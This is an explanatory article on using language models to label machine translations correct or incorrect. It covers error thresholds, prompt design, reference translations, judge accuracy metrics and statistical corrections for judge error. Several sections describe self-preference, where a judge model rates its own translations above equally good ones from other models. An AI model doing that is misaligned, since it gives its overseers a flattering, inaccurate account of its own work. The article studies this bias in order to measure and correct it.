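# Using a language model to judge its own translations as correct or incorrect

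## What it means to call a translation correct

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both translate text and assess translations. To assess a machine translation, a model receives the original sentence, the translation and usually a human translation for comparison, then labels the machine translation correct or incorrect. Models are used for this mainly because human judges who know both languages are slow and expensive. The model judging the translation is often the one that produced it, or a close relative, and much of the research asks how reliable these judgments are.

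Suppose a German shop sign reads *Das Geschäft ist sonntags nicht geöffnet*, and a human translator renders it as "The shop is not open on Sundays." The machine translation "The store is closed on Sundays" is correct, although its wording differs from the human's. Another machine translation, "The shop is open on Sundays", is faultless English but means the opposite of the German.

A program that counts the words a translation shares with the human version ranks the reversed translation above the correct one. The reversed translation contains six of the human version's seven words and no others, while the correct one contains only four. Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct translation therefore also accepts the reversed one.

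BLEU, for many years the standard automatic measure of translation quality, works this way. It counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) lists both failures, high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for paraphrases, among BLEU's limitations. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) gives a real case. Twitter translated the end of an Arabic tweet as "may God forgive you", when the writer had asked God *not* to forgive. METEOR, a measure that also credits synonyms and shared word stems, scored the mistranslation at 0.91 and the correct version at 0.99. METEOR's designers had given less weight to small grammatical words, including "not".

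BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context, has a related weakness because opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appear in similar contexts and so have similar representations. In one of Saadany and Orăsan's examples, a translation that turned happiness into anger scored 0.89, while a harmless rewording of a different tweet ("My love is like clouds" for "Sweetie like clouds") scored 0.52. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) concludes more generally that BLEU and two similar measures are poor guides to quality when a sentence contains a negation, and that BLEU is the worst of the three.

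Researchers turned to language models to judge translations because a model can in principle compare meanings instead of words. In 2023 Kocmi and Federmann introduced GEMBA, a method of prompting GPT models to score translations, and found that it worked well even without a human translation for comparison. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) recounts this history and lists known faults of such judges, including a bias towards their own output and verdicts that change with the wording of the prompt.

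Older measures can still outperform language models. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition between evaluation methods. Language models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but the three leading methods on single segments were chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, all of which compare a translation with a human one. The organisers called this result surprising. The competition used graded scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts, but the single-segment result is more relevant here because a yes-or-no verdict always concerns one translation.

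### The texts and the models

The *source* is the text to translate, the *candidate* is the machine translation being judged, and the *reference* is the human translation. The *translator* is the model that produced the candidate, and the *judge* is the model that labels it. A *binary verdict* labels one candidate as correct or incorrect.

Translation researchers have long distinguished adequacy (whether a candidate preserves the meaning of the source) from fluency (whether it reads as natural and grammatical). The reversed shop sign is fluent but inadequate. Adequacy depends on how the candidate relates to the source, and the reference is only one way of translating that source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, illustrate this with the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." The proposal may be Ravi's or Mohan's.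 If the reference makes it Mohan's, a candidate that makes it Ravi's or keeps the ambiguity is not wrong for that reason. They argue that a judge should treat the source as the authority and the reference as supporting evidence.

Supplying the source does not ensure that a judge relies on it. Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations, replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence, and scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings that reads the source, translation and reference. The average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source, but to 0.45 with the wrong reference, even though the source and translation still matched. Another trained scorer, MetricX-24, relied about equally on the source and reference for translations out of English, but more on the reference for translations into English. Both programs produce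 graded scores and neither is a prompted language model, so the figures do not carry over directly to binary verdicts, but they are a reason to check which text a judge's verdict depends on.

The judge can stand in three relations to the translator:

- **Same model.** One model does both jobs. This is *self-judgement*.
- **Same family.** The judge is a different model from the same developer's line, such as a newer or smaller version, or a model with the same base. This is *same-family judgement*.
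- **Unrelated.** The two models share neither a developer's line nor a base model.

The relation between judge and translator matters because of *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. A judge may also favour output from a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate effect and measures it in a panel where no judge sees its own output. However, the panel chose between pairs of responses and did not label translations.

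In practice, it is hard to establish that two models are unrelated. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a further tie, inheritance, in which one model is fine-tuned from another or trained on its outputs. Fine-tuning usually keeps the two within one family, but a judge from one developer may have been trained on text that another developer's translator wrote. When the training data are secret, an outsider can seldom rule this out, so "unrelated" means little more than "from a different developer".

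### Where to draw the line

Translation errors range from a stray comma to a reversed meaning, so a binary verdict needs a threshold. The strictest threshold allows no errors at all. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, has its judge give a score from 1 to 5 and set a "perfect" flag only for output of native quality with no errors.

A looser rule counts a translation as correct if it has no error that changes the meaning. Saadany and Orăsan's annotators followed a version of this rule, answering yes if a translation conveyed the feeling of the original tweet, even if it contained other errors. The rule doesn't specify how much the meaning must change for an error to count.

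The remaining rule, *no major or critical error*, comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which annotators label each error in a translation with a type and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a widely used version. Its main error types are accuracy (additions, omissions, mistranslations), fluency (grammar, spelling, punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. An error is major if it may mislead the reader by significantly changing the meaning, or if it appears in a visible or important part of the text. It is minor if readers would notice it but lose no meaning. Annotators can also record a preference as a neutral remark, which carries no penalty.

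W3C's *MQM Terminology* ranks error severity from neutral to critical. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because its definition depends heavily on how the text is used. The Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), a European Parliament scheme, keeps it for errors that make a text unfit for use. This disagreement doesn't affect a binary verdict, since major and critical errors both make a translation incorrect.

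The three rules give different results for the shop sign. The misspelt version below is the heading of a notice, so an annotator could well call the misspelling major.

| Candidate | No error at all | No error that changes the meaning | No major or critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The store is closed on Sundays." | correct | correct | correct |
| "The shop is not open on sundays." (in running text) | incorrect | correct | correct |
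| "The shop is not open on Sundys." (as a heading) | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| "The shop is open on Sundays." | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |

MQM also yields a numerical score, which can conflict with the binary rule. Freitag and colleagues assign 5 penalty points to most major errors and 1 to most minor ones, so five minor errors count as much as one major error. In the Parliament's scheme, three minor errors count as much as a major one. A rule based only on severity accepts a candidate with five minor errors and rejects one with a single major error, even when their scores are identical.

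The severity threshold for calling a translation incorrect can change a result more than the choice of judge. In *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), an audit of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, human labelers found an error worth correcting in 24% of 300 candidates and a major error in 5%. The lower threshold is also harder to apply consistently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models match human annotators less well on minor errors than on major ones.

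The right threshold depends on what the labels are for. A company may want to know whether it can publish a translation with no human editing. For this purpose, *LLM-as-a-Jury for Machine Translation Publishability Assessment* (Norris and Yanishevsky, 2026) accepts translations that have no major or critical errors and deliberately allows minor ones. Someone comparing translation systems may want an error rate, which is the share of candidates labeled "incorrect".

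Some research needs a right-or-wrong label for every translated word or sentence before the main analysis. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that fail to translate a word had still found the right concept at an earlier stage of processing. Across 108 language pairs, they counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched an entry in a list of accepted equivalents. This method is transparent and needs little computation, but it marks a good synonym as wrong if the list omits it. A language model could correct such errors by recognising the synonyms, provided that its own mistakes do not do more damage than the errors it corrects.

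### Measuring a judge against human labels

The usual way to assess a judge is to compare its verdicts with human labels for the same candidates. "Truly correct" then means correct according to the human annotators, at whatever threshold they applied. The counts below come from *TermJudge* (2026), an automatic judge of how machine translations render technical terms. They are counts of individual terms, not whole sentences, and the four inner figures can be derived from the rates in the paper to within about one.

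| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: correct** | 1,992 | 362 | 2,354 |
| **Human: incorrect** | 398 | 621 | 1,019 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the human label, here 77%. That is only 7 points higher than the 70% a judge would reach by accepting every term, because most of the terms are correct.

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct candidates that the judge accepts, here 85%. *Specificity* is the share of truly incorrect candidates that it rejects, here 61%. Some papers swap the two names because they treat errors as the thing to detect. Low specificity is a sign of *leniency*, which means accepting too many candidates regardless of their source. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 73%. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

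*Kappa* measures how far two raters agree beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Two raters who assigned labels at random in this table's proportions would agree on about 58% of the terms, so agreement of 77% gives a kappa of about 0.46. The version for two raters is called Cohen's kappa, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups, such as a panel of judges.

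## How a model is made to give a yes-or-no verdict

A judge receives a text prompt and returns a text reply. The label, correct or incorrect, depends on how the researcher writes the prompt and how a program reads the reply. The example prompt below applies the rule that a correct translation has no error that changes the meaning.

```
You are checking translations from German into English.

A translation is CORRECT if none of its errors changes the meaning of the source, and INCORRECT otherwise. Faults of spelling, punctuation and style that leave the meaning intact do not affect the verdict.

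The source text determines the meaning. The reference is one good translation of it, so a translation can differ from the reference and still be correct.

Source: Der Ausschuss hat die Sitzung auf Freitag vorverlegt.
Reference: The committee has brought the meeting forward to Friday.
Translation to check: The committee has postponed the meeting until Friday.

First explain your decision in one sentence. Then write a last line
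that reads either "Verdict: CORRECT" or "Verdict: INCORRECT".
```

The prompt's opening line gives the judge its role and the two languages. The next paragraph defines correctness so that the judge doesn't have to set its own threshold. A longer definition is not always better. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 marked translation errors less well with full definitions of the error types than with a brief description, unless the definitions came with short examples. Rewording the question or changing the language of the instructions can also alter verdicts, as later sections describe.

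The German verb *vorverlegen* means to move something to an earlier date, so the candidate translation reverses the meaning. A good reply would point this out in a sentence and end with "Verdict: INCORRECT". A short program then reads the last line and records a 0. For the candidate "The committee has moved the meeting up to Friday", the right verdict is CORRECT, which the program records as a 1. The program must match the whole word, since a search for "correct" also finds it inside "incorrect".

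Models don't always reply in a consistent format. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT models to rate translations with one to five stars. A two-star rating could appear as "2", "two", "two stars" or a pair of star symbols, and sometimes in a language other than English. Some replies contained no rating.

Researchers deal with unreadable replies in three ways:

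- **Ask again.** Kocmi and Federmann raised the model's temperature, a setting that adds randomness to its output, and kept the first usable reply. Most combinations of model and prompt needed this for fewer than 1% of translations.
- **Drop the candidate.** Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024), in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?*, did this when testing six open models. With one prompt, Llama-2-13B gave no usable score for 535 of 891 English–German translations, so the published result describes only the other 40%.
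- **Count it as incorrect.** Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, followed this rule for a judge of question answering. Human reviewers marked 32 of 41 such answers incorrect, so the rule mislabeled the other nine.

How unreadable replies are counted affects the acceptance rate. Suppose a judge accepts 760 of 1,000 translations, rejects 190 and gives 50 unreadable replies. The rate is 80% if the 50 are dropped and 76% if they are counted as incorrect. The effect can also differ between languages. In Yeom and colleagues' study, unreadable and borderline replies were most common for answers requested in Hindi.

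### Three ways to get a binary label

The prompt above makes the judge write its label as a word. This works with any model, and the judge can reason before giving the label. But the word alone doesn't show how close the decision was.

A second method reads the label from the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this to test whether models could assess their own answers. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probabilities of the two options. They called the probability of the first option P(True), and treated an answer as accepted if it was above 0.5. Expressed relative to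 the two options alone, it is

P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Yeom and colleagues use a version that looks only at the first token of the reply and compares the words "True" and "False" directly:

P(True) = σ(max ℓ_True − max ℓ_False), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here ℓ is a logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability. Each maximum covers several spellings of the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If each word had only one spelling, the two formulas would agree, because a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. In the postponed meeting example, logits of 2.0 for "True" and 4.2 for "False" would give σ(−2.2), or about 0.10, so the judge would reject the candidate.

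With a threshold of 0.5, this method picks the more probable word. Its advantage is that the threshold can be changed, so a cautious publisher could accept only candidates above 0.9. That makes sense only if these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that candidates with a P(True) of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in the zero-shot setting, where values were typically close to 0.5, although correct answers still tended to score higher than incorrect ones. Including worked examples in the prompt improved calibration.

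They also found that answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify, and suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid. Their tests covered trivia, arithmetic, code and similar tasks, but not translation.

P(True) requires access to the model's logits, so Yeom and colleagues used only open-weight models. The first-token version doesn't let the model reason before it answers, and its result can differ from the answer the model would have written. Yeom and colleagues kept the English words "True" and "False" even when the instructions were in another language, because many translations of the two words span several tokens.

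The remaining method asks for a graded score and uses a threshold to turn it into a verdict. Yeom and colleagues' judge scored correctness from 1 to 5, and they counted 4 and 5 as correct. Human reviewers marked 10 of 13 answers that scored 3 as correct, which suggests that the threshold was too strict, though the sample is small.

A scale from 0 to 100 offers less choice of threshold than it seems to, because models judging translations use few of the values. In Kocmi and Federmann's test, GPT-4 gave a score of exactly 95 to 53% of translations when it had a reference. A threshold of 90 would accept 84% of all translations and a threshold of 95 would accept 63%, but a threshold of 96 would accept only 10%. Choosing a threshold for such scores requires human labels.

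### From GEMBA to current judges

Kocmi and Federmann's method, GEMBA, had four prompts, none of which called for a yes-or-no verdict. In two, the model gave a score from 0 to 100. One of these described only the ends of the scale, and the other also described points in between. The remaining two were classification tasks, which the researchers added because scoring might be unnatural for a language model. In one, the model gave one to five stars, and in the other it chose one of five labels, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect translation".

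Even the labels don't convert neatly into correct and incorrect. The second-best one, "Most meaning preserved, minor issues", implies that some meaning is missing but that the loss is acceptable.

Each prompt came in versions with and without a reference translation. Only GPT-3.5 and larger models gave useful results. With the simplest scoring prompt and a reference, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on which of two translation systems was better in 89.8% of pairs, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier measure. On single translations, GPT-4 did slightly worse than the leading measures.

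Later in 2023 the same researchers introduced GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list a candidate translation's errors under the MQM scheme. The prompt includes the source but no reference translation. Rejecting any candidate with a major error turns the list into a yes-or-no verdict, and the list shows the reason for each rejection.

Most translation judges still give scores, error lists or rankings. For the 2025 competition described earlier, Lavie and colleagues asked 12 general-purpose models for scores, without giving them references or worked examples. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had models compare candidates in pairs and kept the one with the most votes. In their tests, this method chose better translations than scoring each candidate alone. Pairwise comparison can't replace a binary verdict, because the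 winner may still be wrong.

Popov and colleagues tested how completely judges list errors, using 600 English–Russian translations that professional linguists had annotated. GEMBA-MQM, running on GPT-5.4, found 45% of the serious errors. The researchers' own system, which combines the error lists of three models, found 82%. A human expert, measured against two other experts in the same way, found 65%.

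A judge that misses a serious error may accept an incorrect candidate. The figures are not specificities, though, because a candidate with three serious errors fails if the judge lists even one of them, and an error that the judge finds but calls minor would not count against the candidate.

### How much a reference helps

A judge can compare the candidate translation with the source, the reference or both. Gain and colleagues warn against confusing *reference-free* judging, which uses only the source, with *source-free* judging, which uses only the reference. A source-free judge can agree well with human scores on average and still fail on omissions, negation or ambiguity, where the source is decisive.

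Qian and colleagues compared these set-ups in eight language pairs and concluded that references are important. Their best judge, OpenChat3.5, had an average correlation with human scores of 0.39 when given only the source, 0.42 when given only the reference and 0.53 when given both. Adding the reference to the source raised its correlation in every language pair, by between 0.04 and 0.26. With Gemma-7B, however, adding the reference lowered the correlation in four of the eight pairs.

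In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) found a much smaller effect. Adding a reference changed the correlation between judge and human scores by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. They studied translations from English meant to suit a stated audience and purpose. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the source, the candidate and a description of the purpose. It gave one score from 0 to 100 for preserving the meaning and another for suiting the purpose. One native speaker per language scored 160 translations in the same way.

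Without a reference, the correlations were as follows:

| Language | Preserves the meaning | Suits the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Each language had only one annotator, so a lower figure may reflect that person's scoring as much as the judge's ability. The main translators in the study were Google's Gemma models and the judge was also a Google model, so the researchers could not rule out shared biases.

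Stronger judges probably explain part of the difference between the two studies. Qian and colleagues used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and a judge that reads the source poorly can gain more from a human translation. Kocmi and Federmann compared models more directly, giving them the same translations and the same prompt. On single translations, adding a human translation for reference improved the older Davinci-003's agreement with humans in all three language pairs, by 0.07 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It improved GPT-4's agreement in one pair, by about 0.05, and slightly reduced it in the other two.

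Two entries in Lavie and colleagues' competition, both using OpenAI's o3 model, offer only weak evidence that strong judges still benefit from references. The entry designed to use references scored 0.549 for agreement with humans on single segments, and the one without scored 0.499. But the first entry also led, by 0.528 to 0.493, in two language pairs for which the competition supplied no references. Something other than the reference must therefore separate the two entries, and it may account for much of the gap.

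The tasks differed as well. Qian and colleagues' references were post-edited, meaning that a person had corrected machine output instead of translating from scratch. When that output is the candidate itself, every difference between candidate and reference is a change the editor chose to make, so the reference almost reveals the correct verdict. An independent reference is much less informative because it differs from even a good candidate in many harmless ways.

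None of these studies separates the effect of the judge's strength from that of the kind of reference, and all of them measured graded scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. A reference that makes little difference on average could still make a large difference in a few cases. In the example prompt, a judge that knows the verb *vorverlegen* gains nothing from the reference, but a judge that thinks it means "postpone" has only the reference to keep it from accepting the error. The second case is a particular concern in self-judgement, because a model that misunderstood the source when translating may misunderstand it again when judging.

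### When judge and reference disagree

A reference protects against such errors only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so when giving binary verdicts on question answering, in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and wrote candidate answers to match each version. They asked 13 judges whether each candidate was correct according to the reference provided, so a candidate that matched a wrong reference should pass when the judge was given that reference.

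On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when randomly chosen answers replaced the reference answers. The most severe failures were cases where the judge rejected a candidate that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, which indicates that the judges could do the task but relied more on what they had learned in training than on the reference. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

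Newer models did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Reasoning also seems to help, since Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

A judge can be right to override the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 verdicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on question answering. In the only error, the judge accepted an answer that did not match the reference but fit another reading of an ambiguous question. In translation, where the source has authority over the reference, a judge that accepted a translation on these grounds would often be right.

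References can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (2026) compares the annotated errors in human references with those in machine translations and concludes that the references are no longer the best translations available. A judge that treats a flawed reference as the standard will reject better candidates.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, found something similar. The judge agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time, but it tended to mark answers wrong when they gave correct details missing from a concise official answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews research on several kinds of misleading signals and concludes that how far a model follows one depends on the task and the signal's form.

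A model judging without a human reference could first translate the source, then compare the candidate with its own version. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a similar method on questions and conversations, with judges answering first and using their own answers as references. The judges got better at catching wrong answers when their own answer was right, but they penalised correct answers when it was wrong. The method looks weak for a model judging its own translations, since its new translation may repeat the candidate's mistake and seem to confirm it.

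Researchers can find the affected candidates by running the judge twice, once with the reference and once without. If the verdict changes, the reference either corrected the judge's misreading of the source or led it to a wrong verdict, and someone who knows both languages can decide which.

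## How a judge's errors distort measured translation accuracy

The simplest summary of a judge's verdicts is the acceptance rate, the share of translations it labels correct. This rate usually differs from the translator's accuracy because accepting incorrect translations raises it, rejecting correct ones lowers it, and the two effects rarely cancel exactly.

Let p be the translator's true accuracy, a the acceptance rate, and Se and Sp the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Correct candidates make up a share p of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction Se of them. Incorrect candidates make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge accepts a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups gives

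a = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show when the acceptance rate is higher or lower than the translator's true accuracy, p. The two kinds of error cancel when p equals (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). The acceptance rate is too high when p is below this value and too low when p is above it. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the value is 75%.

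TermJudge, the judge of technical terms described earlier, accepted 39% of the incorrect terms and rejected 15% of the correct ones. These errors nearly cancelled because the true accuracy, 70%, happened to be near the judge's balance point, so its acceptance rate was 71%. With the same error rates, the judge would accept 80% of the terms from a translator whose true accuracy was 90%, and 57% from one whose true accuracy was 40%.

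*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case from question answering. Gemma 3 12B answered law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Mistral Large read its reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether it led to the right option. Gemma was right 33% of the time, but Mistral Large accepted 72% of its answers. It rejected only 28% of the wrong ones.

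### Comparing two languages

Researchers often compare languages or translators, and may hope the judge's errors affect both sides equally. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 candidate translations in each of two languages and is somewhat less reliable in the second.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct candidates | 700 | 400 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.50 |
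| Correct candidates accepted | 665 | 360 |
| Incorrect candidates accepted | 120 | 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 78.5% | 66% |

The true gap is 30 points, but the measured gap is 12.5. Most of the shrinkage would occur even if the judge were equally reliable in both languages. With language A's error rates, it would accept 62% of the candidates in language B, for a gap of 16.5 points. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the general rule:

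measured gap = (Se + Sp − 1) × true gap

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.55, which gives 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 points. The other 4 points come from the judge's poorer performance in language B, where its lower specificity adds 6 points to the acceptance rate and its lower sensitivity subtracts 2.

A lenient judge inflates measured accuracy more for the weaker language, because that language has more incorrect translations for the judge to accept. Yeom and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind in question answering, where their judge's labels would have shrunk an accuracy gap between English and Hindi from 19.8 points to 3.8.

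### Comparing two translators

Suppose a model judges its own translations and another model's. Both models have a true translation accuracy of 70%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.60 on its own translations and 0.80 on the other model's.

- **Own output:** 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.785
- **Other translator's output:** 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.725

The judge's own translations appear 6 points more accurate, although the two translators are equally accurate. The other translator would need a true accuracy of 78% to get the same measured accuracy. With 1,000 candidates from each translator, a standard significance test would give a p-value of about 0.002, so a researcher could easily report the difference as real. Testing more candidates would make this false difference look more certain.

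The false gap equals the difference in specificity multiplied by 1 − p. It would be 12 points if both translators were 40% accurate, but 2 points if both were 90% accurate. The same difference in specificity can therefore create a large false gap for a low-resource language and a very small one for a pair such as French and English.

A judge may have lower specificity on its own translations because it prefers its own style, because of the repeated misreadings described earlier, or because its translations contain a different mix of errors. For example, a judge that catches 80% of reversed meanings and 40% of subtler mistakes has a specificity of 60% for a translator that makes both equally often, but 40% for one that makes only the subtler kind. The acceptance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

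### Correcting the acceptance rate

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

a = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) derives this adjustment for medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. The adjustment gives 0.385 / 0.55, or 70%, for language A and 0.16 / 0.40, or 40%, for language B, which recovers the full 30-point gap.

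The Rogan-Gladen estimator becomes unreliable when the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) add up to nearly 1. When they add up to exactly 1, the judge accepts correct and incorrect translations at the same rate, so its acceptance rate doesn't depend on the true accuracy. The formula then divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.

When the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the correction formula is valid but of little use. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50 accepts 50% of the candidates when all are incorrect and 55% when all are correct. The acceptance rate therefore varies by only 5 points as true accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, so an error of 1 point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected accuracy.

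The correction can also produce an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. With language A's error rates, this happens when the acceptance rate is below 40% or above 95%, as it may be in a small sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI classifier that looked for similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs.

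### Why borrowed error rates are dangerous

Human labels are expensive, and measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing them reduces the number needed, but it can distort the corrected accuracy for other languages. For example, using language A's rates for language B gives a corrected accuracy of 47% instead of 40%.

Correcting for the judge's errors makes the comparison between the two translators less accurate if the researcher measures the judge's error rates on its own translations and applies them to both. The correction puts the judge's translations at 70% and the other translator's at 59%. The false gap grows from 6 points to 11 because the correction divides the difference in acceptance rates by 0.55. Fiedler shows that any method that shares error rates between models must divide by Se + Sp − 1 in this way, so a poor judge magnifies the mismatch.

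The same thing happened with real data. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, so Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and it caught fewer than 40% of either model's wrong ones. The methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
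|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Acceptance rates, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The uncorrected result has the wrong sign, and correcting it with borrowed error rates makes the error larger. Using separate error rates avoids a confident mistake, but the resulting interval is too wide to be informative. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted Gemma 3's translations less often, by 11.5 points, so in this case the judge's error didn't favour its own model family.

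Similar-looking error rates aren't enough protection either. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the data did not clearly show a difference in Youden's J. The borrowed correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. These tests used multiple-choice questions, but the algebra doesn't depend on the task, so a translation study needs separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity for every combination of language and translator it compares.

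### How precise a corrected result is

Even with separate error rates, the precision of a corrected accuracy is limited by the human labels used to estimate those rates. Suppose people label 100 random candidates in language A and find 70 correct. Only the other 30 can be used to estimate specificity. If the judge rejects 18 of these, the estimate is 60%, but another sample of 30 could easily have given 50% or 70%.

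Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of candidates that only the judge has labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct candidates in the human-labeled sample. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. The researchers add a small adjustment for limited samples. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals built on the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel out.

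The middle two terms are easy to overlook. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several common intervals for the corrected estimate, most of which treat sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in both but performs poorly.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, corrects the judge's acceptance rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It subtracts the human acceptance rate from the judge's on the labeled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's acceptance rate on the remaining candidates. If the judge accepts 78.5% of the remaining candidates in language A, and its rate on the labeled sample is 8.5 points above the human rate, the estimate is 70%. *Prediction-Powered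 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight recent papers that apply the idea to AI evaluation.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, according to how informative it is:

estimate = h + λ(a − a′)

Here h is the share of the labeled sample that humans call correct, a′ is the judge's acceptance rate on that sample, and a is its acceptance rate on the other candidates. Suppose humans call 74 of the 100 labeled candidates correct, and the judge accepts 81 of them but only 78.5% of the rest. The labeled sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so with a λ of 0.62 the method lowers the estimate from 74% to about 72%. With a λ of 0, the method uses only the human labels.

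*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for both versions and proves that even the simpler one has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table below applies these formulas and the one above to the two example languages, with 1,000 judged candidates and another 100 labeled by humans. For simplicity, it assumes that each estimate equals its expected value.

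| Method | Language A (true accuracy 70%) | Language B (true accuracy 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected acceptance rate | 78.5% ± 2.5 | 66% ± 2.9 |
| Human labels only | 70% ± 9.0 | 40% ± 9.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 70% ± 12.5 | 40% ± 22.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% ± 8.0 | 40% ± 10.6 |
| PPI++ | 70% ± 7.3 | 40% ± 8.8 |

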